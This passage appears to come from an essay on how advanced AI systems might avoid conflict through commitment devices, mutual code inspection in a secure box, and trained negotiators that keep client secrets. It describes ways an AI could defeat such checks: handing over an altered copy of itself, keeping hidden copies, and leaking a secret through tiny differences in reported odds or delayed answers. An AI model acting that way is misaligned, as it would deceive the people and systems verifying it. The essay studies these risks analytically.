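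### Promising not to use a secret, or never learning it

In the theorem, B's side learns where the weak point is, and A relies on the device that stops B from attacking it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* why advanced AI systems might fight each other. One deal they describe is a settlement lottery with this protection. A discloses its military strength and a secret technology, and wins the lottery with a probability equal to its chance of winning a war. In return, B commits beforehand not to use what it learns to harm A.

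That commitment has to last as long as the secret is useful. If B's device stops working after a year and the weak point is still there, B has a strong reason to attack, and A can't make B forget what it learned.

Clifton and colleagues also suggest a way to keep B from ever learning the secret. Two AI systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would send back only the information needed to reach a bargain, such as the odds. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a secure box, in which the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside. If a copy tries to send out something the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

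This improves on the kind of outside inspector Iraq lacked. B has reason to trust the report because the copy works for B, and unlike UNSCOM's inspectors, the copy can't leave with the information it has seen.

The box would have to control its messages strictly. The weak point is in one of two places, so B's copy could reveal it with a single yes or no. For example, it could report odds of 0.80 for one place and 0.81 for the other, or answer a second late. The hint needn't be fully reliable, because a sneak attack is worthwhile once B is more than two-thirds sure of the place. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on exactly which answers the copies may give and when, and they would have to trust whoever built the box.

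B can still draw conclusions from the odds, as it can from a mediator's recommendation. This doesn't harm A in this example, because B can't work out where the weak point is from knowing that A is strong.

### Whether the assumptions can hold

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their devices need more transparency and a stronger ability to make commitments than human institutions or AI systems had at the time of writing. They present the theorem as an ideal to work towards.

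The hardest practical problem may be showing that the code one side hands over is the code that will run. A could submit a well-behaved program and let a different program control its missiles. An AI system could hand over an altered copy of itself, or keep other copies hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the problem, but their secure box doesn't solve it, because inspecting a false copy is worthless however secure the box is.

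Reading the code can also expose the secrets that the device was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that governs an agent's strategy separate from its private information, so that the agent can reveal the code without revealing the information. This is easier in an ordinary program than in a neural network, where a commitment may not be stored in any one place. They doubt that AI systems trained by different developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, similarly say that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. Clifton and colleagues add that some private information may be too complex to disclose easily. If B could learn how hard A would fight only by running enormous simulations of A, even an honest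 A might struggle to prove its resolve.

A device also has to bind the side that submits it. A program can reliably control another program, but a government that loses the draw can switch off its negotiator and send in its army. Clifton and colleagues mention that AI systems could commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. That might work for AI systems that already control their own forces, but a government seems unlikely to hand over its army to a jointly built machine to settle one dispute. Anything less would leave it able to fight after losing.

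The theorem also assumes that both sides start with the same probabilities for A's possible types and agree on how each type would fare in a war. Real rivals may disagree about both. Even if B sees everything A has, the two sides could still disagree so much about A's chance of winning that no odds would suit both, just as two governments can interpret the same AI test results differently.

### Too many possible agreements

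Even if all these assumptions hold, A might submit a device that accepts only odds of 0.80 for a strong A, while B submits one that accepts only 0.75. Both B and a strong A would prefer either figure to war. But because the devices don't match, they punish each other, and the two sides fight over a difference of 0.05 in the odds.

Clifton and colleagues stress that better disclosure and stronger commitments can't remove this danger, because each side must choose its commitment without being sure what the other will choose. They suggest giving each agent a series of fallbacks. If the first commitments are incompatible, the agents try a second bargaining procedure, then a third. This would help only if the agents agreed on the fallbacks, though that may be easier than agreeing on the odds. In the example, both devices could include a rule to settle in the middle if their demands are less than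 0.1 apart. Each side would then have a reason to demand a little more than it wants, so the rule might have to give each side slightly less than its own demand would suggest.

Partial progress could also make things worse. An agent that gets better at binding itself can make both its threats and its promises more convincing, and Clifton and colleagues warn that this could lead to greater losses overall. The last row of the earlier table, where B's device threatens to hurt both sides, shows this kind of outcome.

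The early stages of a rivalry between advanced AI systems are a particular concern. Such systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or design more transparent successors. Even if they could do either, the work might take so long that the first system to do it would fall behind.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and making itself readable would take A six months, during which B would gain enough to cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.35. A would get 0.35 if the two sides then settled in the middle, but 0.4 if it fought immediately. A would therefore make itself readable only if B did the same work at the same time, but the two sides can't yet verify such an arrangement. Governments that wanted AI systems to have these tools would probably need to build them before a dispute began.

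### Experiments with commitments

Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI agents can learn to make conditional commitments without reading each other's code. They trained small agents, not language models, by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In every round, each agent proposed what it would do, looked at the other proposals, and decided whether to commit. If all of them committed, the game forced them to do what they had proposed; otherwise, they all acted freely.

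In the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation almost every time, and to betray each other whenever they had no joint commitment. Agents trained separately, with no way to commit, soon settled on betrayal. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the agents accepted the joint proposal more than 99 per cent of the time, whether there were 2, 3, 5 or 10 of them.

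Another game more closely resembles a dispute over an indivisible prize. In each round, one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so there was no agreement on a single round that both would accept. Once the agents could commit to several rounds together, they learned to take turns, which is one of Fearon's substitutes for dividing a prize.

The results show that self-interested agents can learn to use a commitment device when given one that works. The results are weaker evidence about real-world rivals, because the game enforced every agreement and the agents had no private information. Mutual betrayal remained an equilibrium, and in some versions Zhu and colleagues added a training term that penalised proposals if they left any agent worse off than acting alone. Two states that trained their negotiators separately might not both include such a term.

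### Experiments with secrets

Language models already negotiate on people's behalf, and they have trouble keeping private facts private. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested this in situations such as bargaining over a rental or seeking redress for a complaint. Each agent received some facts that it needed to share and others that the other party could exploit. A second model, which had not seen the private facts, read the agent's reply and tried to infer them. A third model scored how much the second had inferred, giving more weight to more damaging facts, and also scored how well the reply served the agent's client.

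| Model | Leakage | Leakage after training | Task score | Task score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | – | 66% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | – | 65% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |

Huang and colleagues trained only the three smaller models, rewarding them for serving the client and penalising them for what the other party could work out. Leakage fell sharply and task scores rose, so the models weren't just refusing to talk. Most of the improvement remained when two of the models were tested against an opponent not used in training. Reviewers found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training, which suggests the models had not learned to lie instead.

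Telling a model to be loyal was less reliable than training it. Such instructions nearly halved leakage by Llama-3.1-8B, but Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with them than without. GPT-5.5 gave away a client's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. After training, an agent's typical mistake was to support a reasonable request with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

These figures are for single replies, but a negotiation has many. If each reply independently had an 11 per cent chance of giving away a particular secret, ten replies would give it away about 70 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the leakage score is an average that includes partial clues, and replies in one conversation aren't independent. Still, a state should hesitate to let a language model discuss the state's weak point with a rival's model, even inside a secure box, unless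 the box strictly limits what gets out.

Huang and colleagues also trained their agents for a simpler task than the one in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example. Huang and colleagues count any private fact that the other party can recover as a leak, so their scoring rewards an agent for keeping such facts secret. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, if A is strong, it needs a negotiator that reveals nothing about its army until B has bound itself, and then tells B's device everything about it.
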